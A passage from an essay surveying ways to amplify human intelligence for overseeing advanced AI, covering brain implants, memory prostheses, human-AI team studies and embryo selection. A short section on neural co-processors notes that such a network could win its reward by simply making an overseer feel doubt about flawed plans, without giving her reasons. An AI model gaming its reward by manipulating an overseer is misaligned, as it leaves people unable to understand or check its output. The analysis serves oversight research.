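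Better hardware mainly reduces errors. Willett and colleagues found that doubling the number of electrodes cut the error rate by 43 per cent. If the trend held, eight times as many electrodes would lower it from 23.8 per cent to about 4.4 per cent. But the woman would still speak at 62 words a minute, so removing every error would take her from roughly 47 correct words a minute to 62, a gain of about 1.5 bits a second.

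### Whether thought itself is slow

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can speak or type. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister cast doubt on this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), a survey of typing, movement, perception and memory. They found that people do all of these at around 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that for typing, for example, this figure counts which key someone chooses, because that changes the text, but not how hard they press it.

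This explains how the brain can be so busy while the rate stays so low. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides a few times a second which face to turn. Each turn takes dozens of coordinated muscle movements, but trained habits, the spinal cord and the shape of the cube guide those movements. If a person makes only a few such decisions a second, an implant can transmit them more reliably but can't speed them up. Zheng and Meister joke that typing with a very advanced Neuralink device might eventually be about as fast as talking on the phone.

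The figure is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Conversation and reading are both above it in the table. It also depends on what the researcher counts as part of the task. For example, how hard someone strikes a key matters in a piano performance but not in typing. Jiang raises a more serious difficulty. Every measurement comes from people acting through their bodies, so these experiments would miss any faster stream of plans or ideas that the mouth and hands were holding back. Jiang leaves open how large such a stream might be, but doubts that it is thousands of times faster than behaviour, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed.

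I think this seriously weakens Musk's case for a faster output channel but doesn't refute it. A modest gain over speech is plausible, but the evidence gives no reason to expect the huge increase that would let people keep pace with a machine.

### Why writing is harder than reading

Current speech implants do not stimulate the brain to give the user feedback, though other implants stimulate it to treat diseases such as Parkinson's or to restore a sense.

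A decoder can work well without anyone understanding how the brain represents speech. It needs examples where researchers know what the person was trying to say, and Willett and colleagues had collected 10,850 sentences by their final day. The decoder can ignore cells whose activity doesn't help it predict speech, and the language model corrects some of its mistakes. Someone who wanted to write a thought into a brain would have no such examples. They would need to know which pattern of stimulation makes a person understand, for instance, that a plan has a flaw, and they could check only by asking that person. The right pattern would probably also differ between people.

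Electrodes are also cruder than the connections they would replace. A current makes many nearby cells fire, regardless of what each cell normally does. Benson-Tilsen writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that nerve cells also often send signals back to the cells that stimulate them. These return signals may matter for learning, and an electrode doesn't provide them.

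Touch is an easier target because the brain area that handles it is laid out roughly like a map of the body, and nobody has a comparable map for arguments or concepts. A surgeon therefore knows where to stimulate to produce a feeling in a fingertip. Jiang cites an experiment in which this kind of artificial touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

Skills would be harder still. Copying a skilled pianist's brain activity into a beginner would fail unless that activity happened to suit the beginner's own hands, muscles and reflexes. Jiang expects stimulation to speed up practice rather than replace it, but leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas directly into the brain. An overseer of AI would need those much more than physical skills.

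### Screens as a brain interface

Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that screens already send information from the internet into the brain, and that the eyes and visual cortex are very good at taking in words. An implant would improve on reading only if it connected new information to what the person already knows, believes and can do, rather than merely depositing data somewhere in the brain. Bostrom made a similar argument against implants earlier, in *Superintelligence*.

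A screen can display a 400-word page, or about 2,400 bits, in a sixtieth of a second, but a reader needs 96 seconds to get through it. If the screen showed a new page every time it refreshed, it would deliver 144,000 bits a second, nearly 6,000 times what the reader can take in. A wider channel would therefore not help. At the same reading speed, someone checking a 50,000-word plan needs 200 minutes to read it. Even if an implant could load the words instantly, she would still have to work out whether the plan was any good.

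They also think that keyboards and mice are hard to improve on. The man in the study by Card and colleagues tried selecting squares with an eye tracker as well as with his implant. When the squares were small, he reached 2.9 bits a second with the implant and 0.8 with the eye tracker. When they were larger, the eye tracker was faster, at 2.6 bits a second against 1.7, and it requires no surgery.

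The best reply is that some of what people know is hard to put into words or pictures. A mathematician may sense that a proof is wrong some time before she can say why. An implant might detect that hunch, or pass it to a colleague. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a link between two brains could give each person access to things the other can't express, though he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy. Jiang lists error signals, shifts of attention and competing plans among the things better implants could detect.

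An experiment by Kunz and colleagues bears on this, although they designed it for another purpose. A participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could partly decode the sequence from her speech area while she held it in memory, apparently because she was silently naming the directions. When they instead showed her sequences as a drawn line, which people tend to remember as an image, decoding fell to chance. The electrodes picked up the memory only when it was in words, which she could have typed. Electrodes in a visual area might have done better, so the experiment doesn't refute the reply, but it doesn't support it either.

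Even if an implant could detect a hunch, the person would need to check it. Several words may be active in someone's brain while she decides which one to say, and Jiang argues that a decoded state counts as her statement only once she has recognised and approved it. An implant that read more of these states would give her more to approve. If an AI module could send a hunch to an overseer's brain, making her feel that a plan was unsafe, she would have a warning but no reasons she could examine.

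### How many connections it would take

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Benson-Tilsen guesses that an implant linking distant parts of one person's brain would need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving. Long-range wiring makes up about half of the human brain but only a tenth of a rodent's, so he infers that it matters a lot for intelligence. Linking two people's brains might require a hundredth as many connections, or about ten Neuralink implants' worth.

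Anatomists estimate that about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain. Neuralink's implant has one electrode for every 200,000 of those fibres, and an implant with a million connections would have one for every 200. Nobody knows how many connections two systems need to think as one, so the fibre count gives only a sense of scale. But an AI module would probably need far more than a thousand electrodes to feel like another part of the brain.

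Inserting millions of electrodes would damage the brain. Benson-Tilsen writes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and that this doesn't scale safely to that many, but he cites no measurements. If each electrode killed ten neurons, a million would kill ten million, less than 0.1% of the roughly 16 billion in the human cortex. That total looks tolerable, but the losses would be concentrated in the areas the implant was supposed to help, and each insertion would also risk hitting a blood vessel.

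Electrodes can stop working even when they haven't killed any cells. In Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, only about 15 per cent of the threads stayed in place because his brain moved up to three times as much as the company had expected, according to Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент*. The company planned to place the next patient's threads 8 millimetres deep instead of 3 to 5. Even so, only about 400 of that patient's 1,024 electrodes were working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink says the signal has improved in 18 of the 20 people implanted after Arbaugh.

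The older, stiffer grids have lasted well. In the study by Card and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each grid could still detect spikes after 19 months. That is good news for patients with 256 electrodes, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with a million.

Ultrasound would avoid putting wires into brain tissue. It detects changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. But the increase comes a second or so after the activity and covers many neurons, whereas the speech decoder needs new information every 80 milliseconds. Ultrasound can also stimulate the brain, but its focus is usually millimetres across, and a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. The skull weakens and distorts the sound on its way in and out.

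Merge Labs's proteins and Subsense's nanoparticles might eventually do better, but both are at an early stage. Forest Neurotech's detection of hearing-related signals is much closer to identifying which part of the brain is active than to reading a sentence from it.

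## What an AI module could add to human thinking

Even if engineers could pass unlimited information between a brain and a computer, they would still have to decide what an AI module should send. A speech implant only has to identify the word someone is trying to say. A module that took part in someone's reasoning would have to produce brain activity that the person experienced as a memory, a doubt or the next step of an argument, and nobody knows how to write software to do this. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* treats this as the fundamental problem with brain-computer interfaces.

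Scientists don't yet know the format in which brains store beliefs and skills. They still disagree even about whether nerve cells in the hippocampus, a region that forms new memories, carry information in how often they fire or in exactly when they fire. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* found that precise timing matters more when people remember categories of pictures, although the cells may use both. If timing does matter more, a module that made the right cells fire the right number of times but at the wrong moments might convey nothing.

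Engineers could avoid writing the code themselves by replaying the brain's own activity, having a learning algorithm search for stimulation that works, or connecting a second brain.

### Replaying the brain's own memory signals

A hippocampal memory prosthesis records from one part of the hippocampus and stimulates another, so that signals can bypass damaged tissue. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* explains that ordinary deep brain stimulation typically delivers a standard rhythm, while the prosthesis delivers patterns based on the brain's own code. Brent Roeder, who works on one such device, says in Physics World's *Neural prosthetic aims to boost memory* that most interfaces leave the brain to work out what to do with an input, whereas his team tries to match what the brain is already doing.

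The closest anyone has come to downloading a memory was in rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, a rat presses a lever, waits for up to 30 seconds and must then press the other lever. *Delaying memory decline* reports that researchers transferred firing patterns from trained rats to untrained ones in 2013 and improved their working memory. But the task only requires a rat to remember one bit of information, namely which of two levers it pressed.

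*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of a memory prosthesis in eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes implanted to find where their seizures began. *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Beck, 2018) describes the procedure. Patients saw a picture, the screen went blank, and they then had to pick out the same picture from four or five. The researchers recorded hippocampal activity during this task and used the correct trials to model the firing pattern that went with successful memory. When they played this pattern back during later trials, short-term memory improved by 37 per cent over baseline. In a second test, patients tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their performance by 35 per cent.

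Robert Hampson said the device boosted the patient's own memory rather than replacing it. It supplied only information that the patient had just seen.

Later results were less impressive. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) covered 25 people from the same pool of epilepsy patients, so it wasn't an independent replication. Patients with no head injury succeeded on 81.1 per cent of trials with stimulation and 70.6 per cent without it. The paper concludes that stimulation helped patients with head injuries more, but its combined figures show a gain of about ten percentage points in every group. This is about 15 per cent over baseline, less than half the gain in 2018. Even these averages are probably too favourable, because the researchers left out pictures of buildings after one type of stimulation had consistently worsened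 memory for them.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried something closer to what a module would need. For each of 14 patients, they derived a stimulation pattern for each of five kinds of picture, such as animals and tools, and applied it while the patient looked at a picture of that kind. Memory improved significantly in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and got worse in five. Patterns from the wrong category improved memory in seven and worsened it in nine, so the patterns weren't very specific to their content. Because each patient could do so few trials, the study had only about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. Nearly all the gains came in patients with impaired memory who had stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four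 patients with intact memory who were stimulated on both sides improved in any category.

A larger study used a simpler method. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed 50 epilepsy patients who had memorised lists of words. In some sessions, software monitored their brain activity and stimulated the left temporal cortex when it detected signs that they would forget a word. Recall rose by 12.4 per cent, while stimulation at random times made no reliable difference. Patients with poor memory gained 21.5 per cent, but those with better memory gained only 2.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. Some of this difference might be luck, because people who did unusually badly on the lists without stimulation would tend to do better on the others, but the patients who had random stimulation showed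 no such pattern.

This kind of stimulation seems to help the brain form a memory when it would otherwise fail to, without carrying any information about the word. People whose memory already works well therefore have less to gain.

The 2026 review *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* cautions that researchers have not yet established how widely the 2018 result applies. Another review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current approaches to memory "still largely exploratory". *From Alzheimer's to PTSD* (Ballon, 2026) reports that Dong Song, who helped develop the 2018 system, now wants to study how memories form in everyday life.

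Even a perfect memory implant would give a person overseeing AI only part of what she needs. She can already look up facts, though with the implant she might recall some that she wouldn't have thought to look up.

### Holding more in mind at once

A module might also extend working memory, the handful of items someone can keep in mind at once. It would read an item from the user's brain activity, store it on a chip and return it when she needed it. Researchers can already decode some of what monkeys hold in working memory from electrodes covering a tiny part of the cortex, and a chip could store the result indefinitely. They have not yet solved how to return it so that she could think with it.

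Someone checking a 40-step plan can already store every step in a notebook, but she may still miss that step 3 undermines step 31 because she can think about only a few steps at a time. A module that returned a stored step to her mind wouldn't help much if that step pushed out another. The module would have to let her consider many more steps together, as if she had more brain tissue. If it compared the steps itself and sent her the answer, it would work like a calculator, and she would be no better at checking plans without it.

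### Letting a network find the right stimulation

The computer scientist Rajesh Rao proposes a way to stimulate the brain usefully without decoding it first. Rao (2018), in *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain*, calls the device a neural co-processor. It contains two artificial neural networks, and *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) describes how they could help a patient who can't grasp objects:

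1. One network, the emulator, learns to predict how the patient's hand will move, given their current brain activity and a particular stimulation.
2. The other network proposes a stimulation, and the emulator predicts the result.
3. The training process compares this result with a successful grasp and adjusts the second network to reduce the difference.
4. The patient's brain also changes with practice, so the co-processor keeps adjusting its stimulation.

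The emulator is useful because people can see whether the hand reached the object, even though nobody knows what brain activity would be correct. Rao suggests that co-processors could eventually also improve memory, perception, skills and knowledge. As of 2018, nobody had validated a co-processor in animals or people, and the 2022 paper tested the idea in a computer simulation.

The method requires a measurable goal. To train a co-processor for overseeing AI, developers could give a person plans with known flaws and reward the network whenever she found one. But the network could earn the same reward by making her feel doubtful whenever a plan was flawed. She would then get the right answers without understanding why they were right, and couldn't explain her objections to anyone else.

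Practice would also take much longer than it does for grasping. Willett and colleagues collected 10,850 sentences for their speech decoder. If a co-processor needed that many plans and the overseer spent an hour on each, training would take her more than five years of full-time work. Developers could shorten the training by letting the second network practise on the emulator, but they would first need enough of her responses to make the emulator accurate.

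### Joining the representations of brains and AI models

A more ambitious proposal is to translate thoughts between brains and AI models. A model represents a concept as a long list of numbers, and similar concepts have similar lists. If brains represent concepts in much the same way, software could learn to translate between the two, perhaps with a linear formula, which only multiplies the numbers by fixed amounts and adds them up. Supporters consider bandwidth the only fundamental obstacle.

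Conduit's early results give some support to the brain-reading half of this proposal, since its model predicts the meaning of what people write more accurately with more data. The results don't help with writing to the brain, because researchers have matched stimulation to what people understood by it only for simple experiences, such as a touch or a flash of light.

Some supporters also expect that people will be able to download skills. Developers can add a skill to an AI model with a fairly small file of changes to its connection strengths, because software can overwrite any connection in the model. An electrode can make a nerve cell fire, but it can't set the strengths of the cell's thousands of connections, which change as the brain learns. *Direct brain-to-brain communication, redux* (2026), a blog post, argues that people succeed in learning to use prostheses and artificial senses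 because the brain learns to coordinate new signals with action and feedback, rather than passively receiving their meaning.

A module could instead store the skill on its own chips. The hybrid could then speak Finnish immediately, but the person would lose the language whenever the module was switched off.

### A design for sharing thoughts

Connecting two people avoids some of these problems because a second brain already produces thoughts that a brain can use. But each brain has its own format, so they would need a translator. *telepathy is algorithmically easy* describes how to train one, assuming implants with vastly more electrodes than today's:

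1. Each person wears a virtual-reality headset and a suit that produces sensations of touch. The software controls what they see and feel, so it can learn which brain activity goes with each experience and how to reproduce it by stimulation.
2. The software learns to predict what each person is about to write or say, starting about one second ahead and working up to ten or more. The author expects this to take a few months and considers it the likeliest point of failure.
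3. A shared translator connects the two people. They learn a mental command for sending a thought, and each controls what they send and receive. The signal starts out weak to reduce the risk of psychosis.
4. The two people talk while sending thoughts, and use the conversation to correct mistakes. If one thinks of paraxanthine and the other takes it for caffeine, a similar molecule, they can discuss the difference.

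The author expects that, after about four months, the pair will share what they have learned faster than they could by talking. With help from a mathematician, the author would bet on understanding most of modern algebraic topology in a week instead of a year. The author gives the method a roughly 55 per cent chance of working at all.

The evidence that software can predict speech several seconds ahead is weak. When a commenter asked for evidence, the author cited a study that reported 45 per cent accuracy for prediction and 68 per cent for decoding at the time. The author conceded that the 68 per cent came from a test with ten possible phrases of about four words each. Identifying one of ten equally likely phrases provides at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), whereas a new four-word phrase contains about 24 bits, at six bits a word.

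The author then cited the 2023 speech implant, whose error rate rose less than threefold when the vocabulary grew from 50 words to 125,000. From this they estimated that software could predict upcoming speech from the larger vocabulary with 60 to 75 per cent accuracy. But the implant recorded its user while she was trying to say the words, so her results don't show how well software could have predicted them seconds earlier.

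Correcting the translator through conversation is the most promising part of the design. The receiver could say what she had understood, which would supply the missing examples of stimulation paired with understanding. At one correction a minute for eight hours a day, four months would produce nearly 58,000 examples. However, she could report only what she could put into words, and the device is meant mainly to share understanding that is hard to put into words. The pair could test for that understanding indirectly, by checking whether she could now solve problems she couldn't solve before, but each test would take much longer than a correction.

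Aeon's *How might telepathy actually work outside the realm of sci fi* makes the more basic objection that the usual idea of telepathy, in which thoughts pass directly between minds without language, rests on a faulty premise. It has less force against a design in which people learn to interpret each other by talking, but it counts against the hope that they could eventually stop relying on language.

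### People with AI compared with AI alone

Anyone can use AI on a screen without surgery, so a module has to offer more than a screen does. Researchers have often compared people who use AI with people working alone, and less often with the AI working alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review that updates itself as new studies appear, found that people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations (SD) higher than people alone across 1,955 results. These are standard deviations of the scores in each experiment, not IQ points. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 SD lower than whichever of the two did better by itself. Individual results varied widely, but a 2024 review that mostly covered older kinds of AI found the same pattern, with a loss of 0.23 SD in the second comparison. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people were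 right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

The effect of pairing a person with an AI system depends a lot on which of them is better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, working together brought a gain of 0.46 SD when the person was better and a loss of 0.54 SD when the AI system was better. It also warns that those experiments predate today's leading models.

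The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its answers. Suppose a system is right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and a person can overrule it. She improves the results only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one, because the system gives nine right answers for every wrong one. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. A faster link to the system wouldn't help her unless it made her better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

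People can still add something when they think differently from the AI. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on a creative search task, while AI-only groups averaged between 64 and 73. The best AI-only group combined two different models, which suggests that variety helped. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI systems make similar judgements when both rely on the same literature and assumptions, so the AI may provide little independent information. This could be an argument against modules, because a module that shaped how its user thought from the start might make her less likely to notice its mistakes.

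Feedback may help people learn when to trust an AI system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found, tentatively, that people worked better with AI when they learned whether their answers had been right. When the AI system explained its advice and people also got this feedback, the two together did better than either alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone. Someone overseeing a superintelligent system might have to wait years to learn whether a plan was good, and a bad enough plan would leave no chance to learn from it.

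These experiments mostly measure average performance with AI systems that aren't trying to mislead anyone, so they don't show that human oversight is useless. A person who wrongly rejects several good plans lowers the average, but she may still be worth having if she also stops one disastrous plan. A module for this purpose should help her understand a plan and find objections to it that the AI system hasn't supplied.

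Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues formally that the capacity of a person's brain limits how much she can validly consent to, however powerful her AI module is. The model assumes that her own brain must do whatever thinking makes her consent valid, and that it can't exchange information with a machine faster than it can process it. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, which Kitamura has no data to test, but the argument shows what supporters of modules would have to dispute. They could argue that a good module, like a good diagram, would present a problem so clearly that her brain had less work to do, although she could also look at a diagram on a screen, without a module.

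### Patients, healthy people and the adult brain

All participants in the memory studies above had epilepsy. *Improved autobiographical memory with central thalamic deep brain stimulation* adds five people with moderate to severe brain injuries, who all recalled more events from their own lives after treatment. Patients with intact memory are the closest available substitute for healthy volunteers, but they showed no reliable gain in Zhang and colleagues' study or with two-sided stimulation in the 2024 study by Roeder and colleagues. Effects in the 2022 paper were also larger in patients with impaired memory. Results in patients may therefore be weak evidence about whether an implant could raise a healthy person above her normal ability.

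Adult brains may also be unable to make full use of a module. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* suggests that the brain may permanently lose some of its childhood capacity to learn, for example by removing long-range connections that it can't grow back. Some supporters of modules want to use drugs to make adult brains as adaptable as a child's, but nobody has tested whether this would help someone learn to think with a module. Adults can learn to use a cochlear implant or a robotic arm, but the brain already has regions for hearing and movement that can adapt to the new signals, and it has no such region for working with an AI module.

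The most informative experiment would give healthy volunteers the same AI system, some through an implant and others on a screen, and compare how well they found flaws in unfamiliar plans. Researchers could test the screen group now, but the implant group would require brain surgery on healthy people and a module that nobody yet knows how to build.

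## Biological routes to higher intelligence, and brain emulation

Nobody knows what an AI module should send to a brain to make its owner think better. Genetic methods avoid that problem, because researchers can look for DNA variants that are more common in more intelligent people and copy them without understanding how they work. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* favours genetic methods for this reason. But evolution had a very long time to spread the same variants, so advocates of this approach have to explain why it didn't.

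### Algernon's law

Algernon's law is named after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence doesn't last. The law holds that if evolution could have made some change to the human brain but didn't, the change wouldn't have helped people leave more descendants. If intelligence is an advantage, a simple change that raises it must have a drawback that cancels the benefit.

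Benson-Tilsen lists several ways around this. Some drawbacks no longer matter. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a brain that used a tenth more would need roughly 40 extra kilocalories a day. That could have been fatal in a famine, but a slice of bread now more than covers it. Engineers can also use materials that were never available to evolution, such as metal wire. And people's goals may differ from what evolution selects for, so they might accept having fewer children in return for a better mind.

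Harmful mutations are the most useful exception for genetics. New ones arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them slowly because it works only through differences in how many descendants people leave. Most people therefore probably carry some variants that make their brains work slightly worse and bring no benefit. A laboratory could select against these variants much more strongly than nature does.

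The law is still a good reason to look for a drawback, but we can't infer from it what the drawback would be. A variant that left our ancestors with fewer descendants might have done so by increasing their appetite or their risk of psychosis.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate the effect of each variant. The effects are tiny. For height, one copy of a variant typically adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of all the variants a person carries. A couple having IVF can get a score for each embryo and implant the one that scores highest.

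Suppose the score explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, the figure that Benson-Tilsen uses. The expected gain from taking the best of ten embryos is then

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.35 × 15 ≈ 5.7 IQ points.

The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SD above the mean. Embryos from the same parents have half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so their SD is √½, or 0.71, times as large. The correlation between the score and IQ is √0.12, or 0.35, and one SD of IQ is 15 points.

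The true gain is probably lower, because scores predict less well within families. A variant that is more common in well-off families will correlate with higher test results even if it has no effect on the brain. Siblings share their parents' circumstances, so that part of the score's predictive power doesn't help parents choose between embryos. This is why *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says it is especially important for embryo-screening companies to test their scores on siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* found that about half of the predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. If the 12 per cent fell to 6, the gain would be 4.0 points. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, gives a steeper drop for a score that predicts years of education, from about 15 per cent among unrelated white Americans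 to about 5 per cent among siblings, and the score predicts almost nothing among people of colour.

Some embryos also fail to develop after a doctor implants them. *PEStimate*, a tool for predicting how screening affects disease risk, showed that earlier models had overestimated the benefit by ignoring this. If half the embryos would fail, choosing from ten is about as useful as choosing from five. This and the weaker prediction within families would reduce the gain to about 3 points.

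Extra embryos add little to the gain. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a couple would need about 1,000 embryos to double the gain they get from ten. Herasight, a screening company, hopes that laboratories will learn to make eggs and sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give couples more embryos to choose from, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. But by the formula above, even the best of a million embryos would gain only about 18 points, compared with the 105 points needed for a gain of 7 SD.

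### What parents could buy in 2026

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", as Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports. Fourteen points is the expected gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't screen would get an average embryo rather than the worst one, so the gain from screening is about 7 points. The company says its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation in ability between siblings, and the formula gives 7.1 points for that figure.

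*Science fictions are outpacing science facts* gives a somewhat lower independent estimate. It assumes that a score of this kind could explain at most 14 per cent of the variation within families, which gives 6 points for the best of ten. The score then available explained 4.9 per cent, or about 3.6 points. Nucleus's figure may be above that ceiling partly because the company corrects for noise. Its data come from a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it estimates how well the score predicts the ability behind the test results. The correction makes sense because parents care about that ability, but its size depends on how noisy the company thinks the test is.

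The advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately pick out the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The watchdog's point holds even if Nucleus is right about the 19 per cent, because the higher-scoring of two siblings would then be the more able one only about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Embryo screening can cost as much as $50,000, plus the cost of IVF, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). The companies told NPR in May that they had helped create dozens, possibly hundreds, of screened babies. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) had concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening yet. Its ethics committee, in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*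 (2025), opposes using it to choose any non-medical traits. The start-up Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence when CBS News published *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

A gain of 6 points is smaller than the 8 points a person's score typically changes when they retake a test a month later. The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* warns that couples who have IVF only for this gain also take on medical risks, including high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth. Embryo screening would not come close to producing someone who could oversee superintelligent AI. It matters to the argument mostly because the genetic scores it uses could also guide much stronger methods.

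### From ten embryos to 10 SD

Embryo selection works only once per generation, because each child has to grow up before having children. Repeated selection would avoid that wait by selecting among cells. A laboratory would make cells go through meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm and reshuffles the parents' DNA. It would then read the DNA of the resulting cells, combine the best ones into new cells and start again. Benson-Tilsen estimates that if someone learned to do this in cells that grow well in a dish, more than 10 SD of selection on the score would take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000.

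He also suggests selecting whole chromosomes. A person has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on one of each, mostly at random. If a laboratory could always choose the better copy from each parent, and every chromosome mattered equally, the child's score would rise by about 3.8 SD, compared with 1.1 SD for the best of ten embryos. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, the child would gain about 20 IQ points.

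Going from the score to IQ means multiplying by the correlation again. Benson-Tilsen rounds it down to a third, so 10 SD of selection becomes 3.3 SD of IQ, or 50 points. This would be an astonishing result, but it is only about half of the 7 SD he thinks people need in order to make AI safe. The table uses unrounded correlations:

| Variation in IQ explained | Where the figure comes from | Gain from best of ten | Gain from 10 SD of selection | Selection needed for 7 SD of IQ |
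|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Earlier published score | 3.6 points | 33 points | 32 SD |
| 12% | Benson-Tilsen's assumption | 5.7 points | 52 points | 20 SD |
| 14% | Estimated ceiling within families | 6.1 points | 56 points | 19 SD |
| 19% | Nucleus's claim | 7.1 points | 65 points | 16 SD |

For 10 SD of selection to produce 7 SD of IQ, a score would have to explain about half the variation in IQ. Starting with able parents would help, since their children would tend to be above average even without selection.

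Genome editing would skip the genetic shuffling and write the preferred variants into a cell directly. One difficulty is that each variant has a small effect. Two copies of a height variant add at most about 2 millimetres, so adding 10 centimetres would take at least 50 edits and perhaps several hundred. IQ also depends on a very large number of variants with small effects. By comparison, He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, tried to alter only one gene.

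An editor also has to know which variant causes the effect, because changing only a nearby variant achieves nothing. Porneso notes that almost all the variants in these scores lie in stretches of DNA with no known function, and many of them may only be near the causal variant. Selection can still work in that case, because it acts on long stretches of DNA that usually contain both variants.

### Whether the straight line holds

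All these estimates assume that each further step in the score adds as much IQ as the last. This holds within the range researchers can observe. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship all the way from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above. About one person in 740 is at least 3 SD above average, but a genome at 10 SD would occur by chance only about once in 10²³ people, so nobody with one has ever lived.

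The line could bend for several reasons. Variants that each help a little might interfere with one another when a person has nearly all of them. The brain might reach some other limit, such as blood supply or the size of a baby's head at birth. Algernon's law also applies more strongly at this extreme, since a drawback too small to notice in one variant could add up over thousands.

Scores also depend on the time and place their data come from. Porneso points out that a score built on the schooling of women in the sixteenth century would predict nothing about education today. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* describes a study of cognitive ability in which the effects of variants on the people who carried them correlated at −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in their parents. Taken at face value, this means that variants that help a child think tend to make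 a parent less helpful. The post tentatively attributes the result to an unidentified flaw in the data. Either way, the result makes it risky to extrapolate to three times the observed range.

Even a perfect genome would not be enough to make a healthy child. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active, and an embryo needs roughly the marks that a natural egg and sperm would give it. Researchers don't fully know what the right pattern is or how to put it into a cell that has spent months in a dish. Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck. The cloning of Dolly the sheep illustrates the difficulty, since 277 reconstructed eggs yielded only one lamb. Laboratories might be able to take chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or embryos, which already have the right marks, but this would limit how many rounds of selection they could do.

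### Objections to engineering children

A child can't consent to the genome that someone chooses for her. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a real disadvantage, but replies that whoever chooses the genome could also select variants that make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. Nobody consents to their genome, however it comes about, and parents make irreversible decisions for their children all the time.

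Selecting an embryo and editing one raise different problems. If the parents had selected a different embryo, they would have had a different child, so the child they have can't complain that another choice would have made her better off, unless her life is so bad that she wishes she didn't exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Editing usually leaves the same child with an altered genome, so she can complain if it goes wrong. The medical geneticist Susan Klugman told NPR that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease as well.

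Another difficulty with this proposal is that an institute that wants alignment researchers would be choosing for its own purposes, or for humanity's, whereas parents who want a healthy child can say they chose for the child's sake. The child might also want a different career. James Tabery, a bioethicist, worries that even ordinary parents will blame a child who doesn't become what they paid for. That blame would be worse for a child whose creators had hoped she would help save humanity.

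The other main objection is that this is eugenics. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* repeats disability advocates' old argument that genetic screening requires a biological standard for a good life and so devalues people who don't meet it. It adds that, increasingly, only the wealthy will be able to afford such a life. Nucleus founder Kian Sadeghi answers that parents want "a better version of themselves" and have no interest in superbabies. Companies also point out that people once condemned IVF itself.

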